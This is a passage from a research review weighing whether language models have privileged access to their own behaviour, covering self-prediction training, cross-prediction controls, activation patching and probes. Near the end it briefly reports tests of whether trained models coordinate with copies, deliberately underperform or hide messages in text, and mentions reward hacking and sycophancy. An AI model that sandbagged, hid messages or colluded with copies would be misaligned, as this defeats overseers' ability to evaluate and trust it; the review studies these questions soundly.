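A simpler explanation for the higher entropy is that the prediction prompt is longer, so attention can spread over more tokens whatever the prompt is about. If entropy is measured in nats and attention were perfectly even, a prompt 1.7 times as long would produce the whole difference. A control prompt of the same length that didn't ask for a prediction would settle whether length is the cause. Even if attention is more diffuse for some other reason, we can't infer which route the model took, because broad attention to a dilemma would be just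 as useful for guessing how a typical assistant would decide.

Naphade and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use one of 50 random labels as the first or second word of its response to a prompt. Afterwards the model could often give the right label when asked what its first or second word would be, although it had never seen such questions in training. They conclude that models can learn to predict themselves from ordinary training. But a model that ignored the question and just responded to the prompt would also give the right label for the first word. The second word is a better test in principle, because a model that ignored the question would give its first word instead. However, the researchers allowed the model to output only the 50 labels, so if only the second word was a label, the model could not have given its ordinary first word as a wrong answer.

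### An experiment that would separate the routes

One LessWrong commenter suggested comparing a model's activations in the direct and hypothetical cases. Similar activations would be suggestive, but they wouldn't show that the model uses them to make its prediction. Activation patching, as described in *Test, then Route* (2026), can show whether it does. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies the hidden state at one layer from one run (the donor) into the other (the base), and checks whether the answer changes. Repeating this at each layer shows where the relevant information is.

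For the country prompt, the test uses a second list, to which the model responds "Chad". The base run asks for the third letter of the response to the first list, and the model says "g", from "Togo". The donor run is the direct prompt with the second list. The experimenter copies the model's state just before it says "Chad" in the donor run and puts it at the end of the quoted list in the base run. If the model reads the letter off a stored response, copying the state at some layer should change its answer from "g" to "a". If the model guesses what most models would say, its answer should change less, because the guess depends on the text of the list, which is still the first one.

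This patch can't distinguish self-simulation from ignoring "if you were asked", since a model could get the letter from a stored response in either case. Distinguishing them requires a patch that changes the response but not the next country. For example, the donor prompt could be the first list with an instruction to reply in a full sentence, so that the model is about to say "The next country is Togo". The base prompt would ask whether the model's response would be a single word, yes or no. The patch should change the answer from "yes" to "no" if the model simulates its response, but not if it only works out the next country, which stays the same.

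The size of the effect can be measured on the scale from *Test, then Route*:

R = (LD(patched) − LD(base)) / (LD(donor) − LD(base))

LD is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers, here "a" and "g". A direct run doesn't answer with a letter, so the donor value would have to come from a wrapped run with the second list. If LD is −2 in the base run, 3 in that reference run and 1 after the patch, R is 3/5, or 0.6. A patch can also break the model, so *Test, then Route* counts a changed answer only if the two permitted answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. A further control is to copy in a random state of the same size, which shouldn't have the same effect.

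As of October 2026, no published study seems to patch states from a direct run into a wrapped one. Naphade and colleagues swapped attention in the other direction, from the predicting run into the immediate one, and transferred an attention pattern rather than a response. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) has a design that would be easy to adapt. It copies states from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers the same question immediately, and the source and target positions don't have to correspond.

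The closest causal evidence comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The model had chosen its topic freely and correctly said no. The researchers then replaced the stored internal values for the user's question with those from a more specific question, such as one that led to an answer about haggis. This could make the model wrongly report that the beginning wasn't its own. The model's report therefore seems to depend on something like an intended response, stored while it read the question. The patching experiment would test whether the model also uses such a record when the question is only hypothetical. Llama's weights are public, so the experiment is feasible on the same model.

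## Training a model to predict itself, with a second model as control

After finding that untrained models predicted themselves poorly, Binder and colleagues trained them for the task. With the country prompt, their procedure is:

1. Give the model the direct prompt at temperature 0 and record its response, "Togo".
2. Extract a property of the response, such as its second character, "o".
3. Quote the direct prompt in a wrapped prompt that asks for this property, with "o" as the correct answer.
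4. Fine-tune the model for one pass over about 30,000 such questions and answers, leaving out prompts that it refused.
5. Ask property questions about prompts from other datasets, and compare the answers with the fine-tuned model's own direct responses.

The training questions came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries, lists of colours, choices about wealth, choices about power, and science questions. The test questions came from six others: sentences from stories, lists of animals, lists of English words, choices about short-term gain, choices about self-preservation, and exam questions. The test prompts were new, but the properties were the same as in training. For example, a model that had learned to give the second character of a country's name had to give the second character of an animal's name.

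GPT-4o's average accuracy on the test datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Part of these gains only reflects fewer refusals, and they varied a lot between properties:

| Property of the response | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
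| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Takes a given ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Is one of two named options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Llama gained most on the first word, but this property is the weakest evidence of self-prediction. When the response is a single animal or English word, its first word is the whole response, so a model could ignore the entire wrapper and still be right.

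Three of the four trained models were also slightly better at predicting the first word of a response than its first character. The first word determines the first character, so if the two scores cover the same prompts, some character errors must come from spelling and not from getting the response wrong. The fourth model, GPT-4, scored 41.6% for the word and 62.1% for the character.

### Asking an outsider the same questions

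A higher score after training doesn't show where the model's information comes from, because the model could have learned from 30,000 examples what its responses tend to be like, as an observer could. Binder and colleagues therefore used a method called cross-prediction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of facts about Llama's responses that Llama had received, then asked both models about Llama's responses to new prompts.

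This follows from how they define introspection. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model given the first model's training data does not. In practice, the second model had only examples of the first model's behaviour. The researchers assume these examples are roughly as useful as the full training data, and they acknowledge that it might be possible to work out a fact from the data even if another model fails to predict it.

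Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, Llama's advantage in the first comparison can't be explained by Llama simply being better at this kind of question. GPT-3.5's advantage over the other models that predicted it was statistically significant but only 0.8 percentage points.

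The second model might have needed more training examples, so the researchers varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama was 30.8% with 1,000 examples, 35.2% with 10,000 and 35.1% with 30,000. The paper doesn't explain why the 35.1% figure is higher than the 31.8% in its main comparison. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

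However, more examples from the same six datasets may not help the outsider much with animals. The results on new prompts from the training datasets are therefore important, because the outsider had the most relevant evidence there. The self-prediction advantage appeared on those prompts too. GPT-3.5 did not show it, perhaps because it was poor at predicting several properties, including the second character.

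The word "you" in the wrapper may also have handicapped the outsider. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced "you" with "another model" when training GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below the 48.6% that GPT-4 achieved on itself in this comparison.

### What the outside models learned instead

Binder and colleagues also chart every model's predictions against every model's responses. All nine cross-trained models in the chart predicted their own responses better than those of the model they were trained to predict. GPT-4o trained on facts about Llama correctly predicted Llama's responses 32% of the time and its own 42% of the time. Llama trained on facts about GPT-4o correctly predicted GPT-4o's responses 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time.

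This result is striking because the training examples included none of these models' own responses. GPT-4o matched itself 31% of the time before training and 50% after training on its own responses. Training on Llama's responses therefore produced a gain more than half as large. Some of this gain came from fewer refusals, and the fine-tuned model's responses may also have become easier to predict. The simplest explanation for the rest is that training taught GPT-4o how to answer property questions, and it answered them by working out its own response, whichever model the examples were about.

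If that is right, the result is good evidence against the theory that models only guess what language models in general would say, because such a guess would not favour the model's own responses over those in its training examples. But it also weakens cross-prediction as a control. The second model was supposed to show how well someone could predict Llama from the training examples alone. If it kept reporting properties of its own responses, it used those examples poorly, and another method might predict Llama better from them.

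Changing the pronoun only partly addresses this worry. It shows that the wording wasn't the main obstacle, but a model told to predict "another model" could still base its answers on its own response. It would help to know whether GPT-4o also predicted itself better than GPT-4 after that training.

The sceptic's objection from the LessWrong debate also still stands, because a model that ignored the words "if you were asked" would still predict its own answers better than a second model would. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a dispute over whether this advantage only reflects similarity between models, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for two smaller models predicting the effect of changes to a prompt.

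### Probabilities that nobody trained

Because the models had trained only on their most likely responses, nothing had told them whether "Togo" had a probability of 0.95 or 0.35. Binder and colleagues compared their calibration with that of the cross-trained models, using the mean absolute deviation. Training on itself had cut Llama's error on second characters from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while the cross-trained model's error was 21.3. Over four properties, the errors were:

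| Property | GPT-4o, self-trained | GPT-4o, cross-trained | Llama, self-trained | Llama, cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| One of two options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

GPT-4o's predictions about itself were better calibrated than the cross-trained model's on all four properties. Llama's were not better calibrated on ethical stance, where its error was larger than the cross-trained model's and close to the 24.8 points it had before training. On the two-option property, training reduced Llama's error only from 14.0 to 12.9 points.

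The researchers take these results to suggest that the model simulates a whole distribution of responses, not just the top one. This is plausible, but a model that predicted only its top response could also look calibrated. Its predictions would be least certain when several responses were nearly tied, which is also when its real distribution is spread out.

They also find it notable that predictions were calibrated for the second and third most likely properties. For GPT-4o's second characters, the error was 22.1 points for the most likely property, 4.5 for the second and 3.8 for the third. But errors tend to be small when the probabilities themselves are small. If the third most likely letter has a probability of 0.04, a model that gives it zero is only four points off. The 22.1-point error for the most likely property is more informative, and it isn't especially good.

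### Changing the responses and asking again

If a model had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should go out of date when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 direct responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. In their illustration, the model used to continue "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" and now says "China". When asked what the second character of its answer would be, it should say "o" if its predictions are out of date and "h" if they have changed with its behaviour.

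The test used only prompts on which the model's response had changed. On average, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For ethical stance, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%. Ethical stance is a yes-or-no property, so when it changes, every prediction must match either the new behaviour or the old, and the 76.0% should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

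GPT-4 gave a similar result, 33.6% for new behaviour and 12.2% for old. Llama's result was weaker, at 30.4% and 19.5%, and on the two-option property its predictions fitted its old behaviour more often than its new behaviour (69.6% of the time). The GPT-3.5 figures aren't usable. They are identical to that model's accuracies before and after self-prediction training, and on the two-option property they add up to 157.7%, so the chart probably shows the wrong data.

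The test makes memorized self-descriptions an unlikely explanation for the GPT-4o and GPT-4 results. It is weaker evidence against the view that the models ignore "if you were asked", because a model that just answers the quoted prompt would also give its new answer. The researchers argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 responses would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they report no cross-prediction result for the changed model.

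Models also began to lose the ability to predict themselves when trained on more than 1,000 samples of new behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction questions would reduce this decline, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple.

In their experiment with random labels, Naphade and colleagues did no self-prediction training. They trained Qwen3-8B only on direct responses to 500 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and then asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" They show in a chart that the model gave the trained label more often than before, but they don't give its accuracy in the text.

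Because the labels were random, knowledge of the subject or of other models would not help the model guess them. This is an advantage over using animals and countries. But the training makes a label more likely after the text of a particular Dolly question, and the test prompt contains the same text. The model can therefore produce the label even if it ignores the added sentence about its first word.

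Restricting the output to the 50 labels also makes even a weak association look strong. Suppose the unrestricted model gives the trained label a probability of 0.002 and each of the other 49 labels 0.00001. It would almost never output the trained label. When only the 50 labels are allowed, the trained label's probability rises to 0.002/0.00249, or about 80%.

Two additions would make the experiment more convincing. One is to follow the Dolly question with an unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of France?", under the same restriction. If the model still outputs the trained label, its answer didn't depend on being asked about the first word. The other is to lift the restriction and ask for the last letter of the first word, which a model can't get right by repeating the label.

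### Training moves the target

Fine-tuning on wrapped prompts also changes the model's responses to direct prompts, because the same parameters produce both. The fine-tuned model therefore behaves slightly differently from the original model, whose responses supplied the training answers. For this reason, Binder and colleagues trained the outsider on the fine-tuned model's responses. This should have given the outsider a slight advantage, because its training examples came from the same behaviour it had to predict.

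In the chart of all models, GPT-4o's predictions matched the original GPT-4o's responses, which it had learned from, only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for its own new responses. For GPT-4 the figures were 39% and 52%, and for Llama both were 49%. GPT-4o and GPT-4 may have tracked the changes in their own behavior without being told about them, or their new responses may simply have been easier to predict.

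Training can make responses easier to predict by making them less varied. Suppose the second letters of the animals a model names are evenly spread over "a", "e", "i" and "o" before training, and that afterward 70% are "a" and 10% are each of the others. Guessing "a" every time would then be right 70% of the time instead of 25%, although the model has learned nothing about itself. The entropy of the letters, a measure of how varied they are, would fall from 1.39 to 0.94 nats.

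Binder and colleagues adjust for this by discarding test prompts until the responses before and after training are about equally varied. In the example, out of every 100 prompts, they could keep 10 for each letter, so that guessing "a" would again succeed only 25% of the time. With the adjustment, GPT-4o's predictions in the behaviour-change test matched its new behaviour 36.3% of the time and its old behaviour 21.3% of the time, almost the same as without the adjustment. They publish adjusted figures only for that test, not for the rise from 32.6% to 49.4%.

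The adjustment can't account for every way a model can become predictable. If a model learned always to repeat the last item in a list, its responses would be as varied as the lists, but anyone who knew the rule could predict them perfectly. The cross-prediction experiment handles this case better, because a second model trained on thousands of examples should learn the rule too.

A model's responses can also become more like those of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* controls for this with a predictor that never consults the model and uses only the average behaviour of other models:

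self-specific gain = gain of the model's self-reports − gain of the other models' average

If both models become more accurate by the same amount, the trained model has become more typical and no better at describing itself. When the researchers repeated the property training on Llama-3.3-70B, its self-reports improved on DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions about people. The self-specific gain was essentially zero, so the improvement came from the model becoming more predictable. This result concerns overall tendencies and doesn't show that the gains on single prompts have the same cause. But it does show that the problem occurs in practice, and the same subtraction would be worth doing for second characters.

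### Where the training did not help

Even after training, models could not predict much about long responses. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, whether their review of a film would be positive, and how many words a response would have. Most models did no better than the most-common-answer baseline. The researchers suggest that a model can't simulate so many tokens before it has to answer. The models' near-failure to predict the third word of a response fits this explanation, though the third-word score depends on longer responses, without the single animals and words that make the first word easier to predict.

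They left these harder properties out of the main comparison because if no model can predict a property, there is no advantage to measure. That is reasonable for testing privileged access, but it means the 49.4% average comes from properties the researchers already expected to be predictable.

The result was different for sycophancy. After answering a question, the model had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama was 74.5% accurate after training on this task, compared with a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, reached 76.5%. This may be because models tend to change their answers to difficult questions, and another model can judge difficulty equally well. Llama's predictions are still useful to an operator, but there is no sign that they came from privileged access.

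Reaching 74.5% also required training on sycophancy itself. GPT-4o with only the general property training did not get significantly better at detecting when a user's opinion or an "Are you sure?" would sway it, or at predicting whether its answer would be correct. It and the models it was compared with all scored between 47% and 55%.

Transfer to other tests was just as limited. On Predict Tokens, which closely resembles the training task, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.41. Binder and colleagues had trained a control version of GPT-4o on similar tasks with solved examples in each prompt. Its score stayed at 0.26, so familiarity with the format doesn't explain the gain. The researchers found no clear improvement in a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself, deliberately underperform on a test, or hide messages in text.

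## Separating self-access from similarity between models

GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses less accurately than Llama did, even though both were trained on the same number and mix of facts about those responses. Llama may have had access to something about itself that GPT-4o lacked. The result could also arise solely because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. In that case, Llama could predict its own responses better even if both models ignored the words "if you were asked" and just answered the quoted question.

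A better comparison for Llama would be a near-copy, such as a model that the same developer trained on the same data with a different random seed. If the near-copy predicts Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, the similarity between the two models is enough to explain Llama's success. If Llama predicts itself better than we would expect from their similarity, there is a same-model effect.

### Measuring resemblance between 21 models

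Song and colleagues looked for this effect in 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They didn't train any model to predict itself. Some are base and chat versions of the same model, and some of the OLMo models differ only in random seed.

Each test item has two candidates, either two sentences or two words that could follow a text. As before, the direct score, D, is the difference between their log-probabilities. The question score, Q, is the log odds that the model picks the first candidate when asked, averaged over both orders of the candidates. One of the texts is "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing", with the candidates "marriage" and "fielder". If a model gives "marriage" a probability of 0.5 and "fielder" 0.00005, D is log 10,000, or 9.2. If it picks "marriage" with probability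 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other, Q is the average of log 9 and log 4, or 1.8.

The researchers then calculated the correlation, over all items, between model A's question scores and model B's direct scores. They did this for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. A high correlation means that A's answers predict B's probabilities well.

They measured similarity in two ways. The first ranks pairs by relationship, from the same model, through copies with different seeds, base and chat versions, and members of one family, down to unrelated models. The second is the correlation between the two models' direct scores, which involves no questions at all. A linear regression combines both:

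r(Q_A, D_B) = a + b · r(D_A, D_B) + c

The term c is zero when A and B are the same model and has a separate value for every other relationship between them. A same-model effect would make these values negative, because a model's answers would fit other models' probabilities less well than similarity predicts.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". All the models beat chance with both methods, but the methods often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. The same-model analysis used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. On these pairs, the correlation between Q and D never exceeded 0.25, even within a model. It was 0.03 lower between unrelated models than within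 a model, and no other relationship differed significantly. In the full regression, c was +0.05 both for unrelated models and for members of the same family, which is the opposite of what a same-model effect would produce.

### Choosing the next word

The second experiment is closer to a comparison between direct and wrapped prompts, because D comes directly from a next-token distribution. It uses four sets of 1,000 texts, each text with its last word removed. The model chooses between the removed word and another word that is about as common.

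The first set comes from important Wikipedia articles, which were probably in the training data. The second comes from news articles from late October 2024, which probably weren't. For the third set, the researchers replaced each word in the news sentences with another word of the same part of speech, which produced nonsense with roughly normal grammar. The fourth set contains random strings of words.

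The last two sets are better for testing whether a model has access to its own preferences. On real text, every model assigns "marriage" a higher probability than "fielder", so any competent model's answers will roughly match every other model's probabilities. A random string has no correct next word, so models are less likely to agree on one.

The table below shows the results, with asterisks marking values of c that differ significantly from zero. The second column gives the average correlation between a model's question scores and its own direct scores, derived from the regression.

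| Text | Correlation with own scores | b | c, different seed | c, base or chat version | c, same family | c, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.012 | +0.007 | +0.048* | +0.048* |
| News | 0.39 | 0.83 | +0.013 | +0.006 | +0.055* | +0.070* |
| Nonsense | 0.16 | 0.49 | +0.012 | +0.015 | +0.065* | +0.079* |
| Random words | 0.18 | 0.56 | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.065* | +0.089* |

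All sixteen values of c are positive, so there is no sign of a same-model effect. For example, suppose an unrelated model's direct scores on the news texts correlate at 0.9 with A's. The regression predicts that A's answers will correlate at 0.38 with that model's scores, compared with 0.39 for A's own. If similarity alone determined the correlation, it would drop to 0.31.

The researchers repeated the analysis with only the largest models (about 70 billion parameters or more) and again found no significantly negative c. Larger models' answers fit all models' probabilities better than smaller models' answers did, but they did not fit their own model's probabilities especially well. A large model's answers may therefore be a better guide to how language models in general continue a text.

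The closest comparison is among the OLMo models, which include, at each of two sizes, three copies with different seeds and a final model that averages their weights. A model's answers correlated about equally with its own scores and with the other OLMo models' scores. Across the grammar and word sets, the correlation with its own scores was between 0.011 lower and 0.008 higher, and none of the differences was significant.

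### How much this null result rules out

The regression would find no same-model effect even if the models did have self-access. If a model reported its own preferences perfectly, its question scores would equal its direct scores, so both would correlate equally with another model's direct scores. Similarity would then explain every correlation, so b would be 1 and c would be 0. Adding random noise to the answers would shrink all the correlations by the same proportion, so c would still be 0.

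Weak self-access is also hard to detect by comparing near-copies. Suppose two copies' direct scores correlate at 0.98, and one copy's reports of its own preferences are so noisy that they correlate at only 0.18 with its own direct scores. We would then expect those reports to correlate at 0.176 with the other copy's direct scores. The experiment couldn't detect a difference of 0.004, so finding no difference between the copies would be little evidence against self-access this weak.

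The low correlations are better evidence against strong self-access, at least on the nonsense and random texts. A model that always chose the word it preferred, with the same confidence each time, would have a correlation of about 0.8 if its preferences were normally distributed around zero. The observed averages were 0.16 and 0.18. This argument doesn't work for Wikipedia and news, where the models almost always preferred the original word under both methods. The correlation there mostly reflects whether they were more confident when the gap in probability was larger, so a model could name its preferred word every time and still have a correlation near zero.

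The wording of the questions is another limit, because only two of the six next-word questions and three of the eight grammar questions are about what the model would produce. A model can reasonably answer the others from its knowledge of English instead of its own probabilities. Separate results for the two next-word questions about what the model would produce would be the most relevant to self-prediction, but the main results average over all the wordings.

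Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a positive result, and suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained their models and didn't control for similarity.

### A self-advantage without training

Naphade and colleagues found an advantage without any self-prediction training. In their benchmark, the model names the k-th word of a reply and predicts a choice in an ethical dilemma. Two other tasks work backwards from the model's output. In one, the model sees a response and picks the question that led to it from five versions with similar meanings. In the other, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh run of the same model tries to guess the word.

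For each task, other models also try to predict the target model's results. On average, models predicted their own results better than other models did, a difference that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). This comparison is a sensible way to avoid mistaking ability for self-access, because every model can serve as both target and predictor, so a generally capable model raises the scores on both sides.

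But the comparison doesn't control for similarity. If a model bases its clues for "beach" on its own associations, a second run of that model will share them and guess the word more easily, even without self-access. Likewise, a model that resolves an ethical dilemma instead of predicting its choice will match its own later choice better than an unrelated model would.

It is also unclear how strong the comparison models were. In the text, the comparison figure is the average over all other models, but in the chart caption it is the average of the best-scoring ones, which would be much harder to beat. The benchmark includes three GPT models and three Gemini models, so one could check whether a Gemini model's advantage in predicting itself shrinks when it is compared only with other Gemini models. The Gemini models aren't near-copies of each other, but this would at least show whether similarity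 matters.

### Giving the outsider the same evidence

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, tested whether a model that sees its original conversation can tell if an edit to it would change the model's behaviour. A trained outsider did as well as the model itself. The questions come from real conversations in which a model did something unexpected. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code produces, but this fell to 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

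One test for privileged access used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. They were then tested on new cases, 1,497 for Qwen and 1,392 for Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

This result differs from the others because resemblance gave the models no visible advantage either, perhaps because the conversation already shows what the target did, so an outsider doesn't have to infer the original response. The edit may also reveal enough for any model to guess its effect. Self-access adds little when a model can answer well without it, and Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation and had no training on the target, did about as well as the trained models.

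Another possible reason is drift. The training labels describe the original model, and fine-tuning might have changed its behaviour so much that the labels no longer applied. In another run with Qwen3-8B, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's next-token distributions in ordinary conversations. This kept the KL divergence from the original model to 0.03 but didn't improve the predictions, so drift is unlikely to be the main reason.

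### Predicting a model without asking it

Similarity between models can also help predict a model's behaviour. Over the nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves*, the average of other models' measured rates correlated at 0.53 with the target model's behaviour, compared with 0.24 for the target's own predictions from the exact test items. The correlation for the other models' average was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but −0.09 for following policies in agentic tasks.

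Comparing a model's self-predictions with the other models' average is unfair to the model, because the average uses results from real tests and the model has only the questions. The paper instead uses the average as a control, to test whether self-predictions contain information that other models' behaviour doesn't. With this control, plain self-reports had a correlation of 0.04 with behaviour, which is indistinguishable from zero. Predictions based on the exact items had a correlation of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This remaining correlation may reflect a small self-specific signal, but it could also come from a good reading of the items that the other models' average doesn't capture.

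The researchers also gave six models each other's records, to see whether a model learns more from its own past behaviour than from another's. Both kinds of record were about equally useful, with an average correlation of 0.24 when models read their own records and 0.25 when they read the others'.

When the researchers showed the models exact test items and asked them to predict a named model's accuracy in school and university subjects, the predictions fitted the answering model's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The cross-trained models of Binder and colleagues did something similar. A model that reads a question also begins to process it as if answering, and this seems to influence its predictions about any model. However, the self-advantage on the school and university subjects appeared in the development data but not in the final test data.

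The study's main training experiment used a quantity that similarity between models does little to help predict. Models answered yes-or-no questions about behaviours such as wanting power, with either "yes" or "no" expressing the behaviour, depending on the question. The quantity was the gap between how often a model affirmed a behaviour when that took a "yes" and how often it did so when that took a "no". For example, a model with rates of 70% and 40% has a gap of 30 percentage points. The models' overall rates of agreement were strongly correlated with one another, but their gaps barely were.

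The researchers trained each of four models on its own measured rates, then tested it on 40 new categories of behaviour. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured gaps, and how much training changed the measured gaps.

| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
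| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Llama's behaviour changed most, and its predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. The paper nevertheless says that Llama partly describes the model it used to be. That description suits Qwen better, because Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour more closely. As with Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o, Llama may have tracked its own changes or simply become easier to predict.

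The experiment did not train a different model on the same records. Such a model might have learned Llama's gaps just as well, so the large gains show that models can learn to describe themselves, but not that they have privileged access to themselves.

### Keeping only the questions on which models disagree

If two models behave alike on most questions, an average over all questions can hide what is specific to each model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked separately at questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. They trained probes on a model's hidden states, recorded at the end of a question, to predict whether a target model would answer it correctly. They didn't ask the models anything about themselves. A self-probe uses the target's own states, and an external probe uses another model's states for the same question.

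The study used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. When all questions were included, external probes mostly did as well as self-probes. The models' correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe that detected whether Llama would succeed also predicted Qwen's success well.

On the questions where they disagreed, self-probes did significantly better in all nine combinations of target model and factual dataset. Self-probes had no such advantage in maths. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on whether a particular model has memorized the fact, while success in maths depends more on how hard the problem is. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes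 from retrieving a fact.

The self-probe's advantage over external probes was small. The study measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a question the target gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. In a version of the test that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the biggest difference in AUC averaged over layers was 0.034, for Gemma on trivia questions. The reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the best external probe. Three of the twelve factual comparisons in that version were not significant.

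Selecting questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails may also exaggerate the difference. If an external probe partly detects whether its own source model will succeed, that makes its predictions about the other model less accurate on these questions. But this can only happen if hidden states contain information about the success of the particular model they come from, which is what the study was designed to show. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that such information exists. It doesn't show that a model can use it to answer a question about itself.

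### Why the results conflict

The clearest conflict is with *Training language models to explain their own computations*, by Belinda Li and colleagues. According to Ashuach and colleagues, models fine-tuned to explain their own internal computations, such as what their features encode, did so better than outside models. *Would this change your answer?* found no privileged access in its own test of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but notes that Li's group found it with the same two models.

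In that experiment, the prompt contained a hint, such as a suggested answer, and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. *Would this change your answer?* gives two possible explanations for the different results. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears only in some set-ups. Or a model may have to learn how the target usually behaves before it can learn to use any inside information. Learning the target's usual behaviour takes fewer examples when every question is about a hint than when the questions cover thousands of different behaviours.

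A simpler possibility is that a model predicts what it would say without the hint by answering the question as if the hint were absent. Its own answer is a better guide to its behaviour than another model's answer. This works for any short task in which the model can privately produce its own response. It works less well when the response is already visible and the model is asked what caused a mistake in it, or when the model is asked about a rate over many situations.

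| Study | What is predicted | Self-prediction training | Control for similarity | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short responses | Yes | None | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Preferences between words or sentences | No | Near-copies and a regression | No |
| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices, questions and clues | No | None | Yes |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Effects of editing a prompt | Yes | None | No |
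| *Strangers to Themselves* | Rates of behaviour | No, in the main tests | Average behaviour of other models | Little or none |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Correctness, from hidden states | Probes only | Questions on which models disagree | Yes, for facts only |

Training alone can't explain the pattern, since there are positive and negative results both with and without it. It may still explain part of the difference between the results of Binder's group and Song's. A model without this training could have information about its preferences but never have learned to report it. The small advantage of the self-probes is compatible with this.

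The control for similarity matters more. The two studies where models showed a clear advantage in answering questions about their own output compared them with different models and did not adjust for how different those models were, so similarity could explain the advantage. The negative results aren't decisive either, because most come from tasks where inside information would help a model little, or from a regression that would miss its effect.

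A stronger test would combine parts of these designs. The experimenter would train one OLMo copy to answer property questions about its own responses, and train a second copy, differing only in its seed, on the same questions and answers about the first. The test would use only prompts to which the two copies reliably give different responses, so that the second copy couldn't benefit from resembling the first. If the second copy did equally well, the training examples would be enough to predict the first copy's responses. If the first copy did clearly better, it would have to be drawing on its own computation. The experimenter would still need questions about the form of the reply to show that the first copy wasn't just answering the quoted question.

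## What a match or a mismatch says about self-knowledge

Suppose someone ran the test with two copies of OLMo, and the first predicted its own responses clearly better than the second predicted them. Researchers would still disagree about whether the first copy had introspected, because they define introspection in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), "self-knowledge" usually means knowledge of one's own sensations, thoughts, beliefs and other mental states, but philosophers agree little on what distinguishes it from other knowledge.

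Suppose a model says "Togo" where most others say "Honduras", and correctly predicts its answer by ignoring "if you were asked" and answering the quoted question. This case brings out most of the disagreement, because it isn't obvious that the model has introspected.

### Four definitions applied to one case

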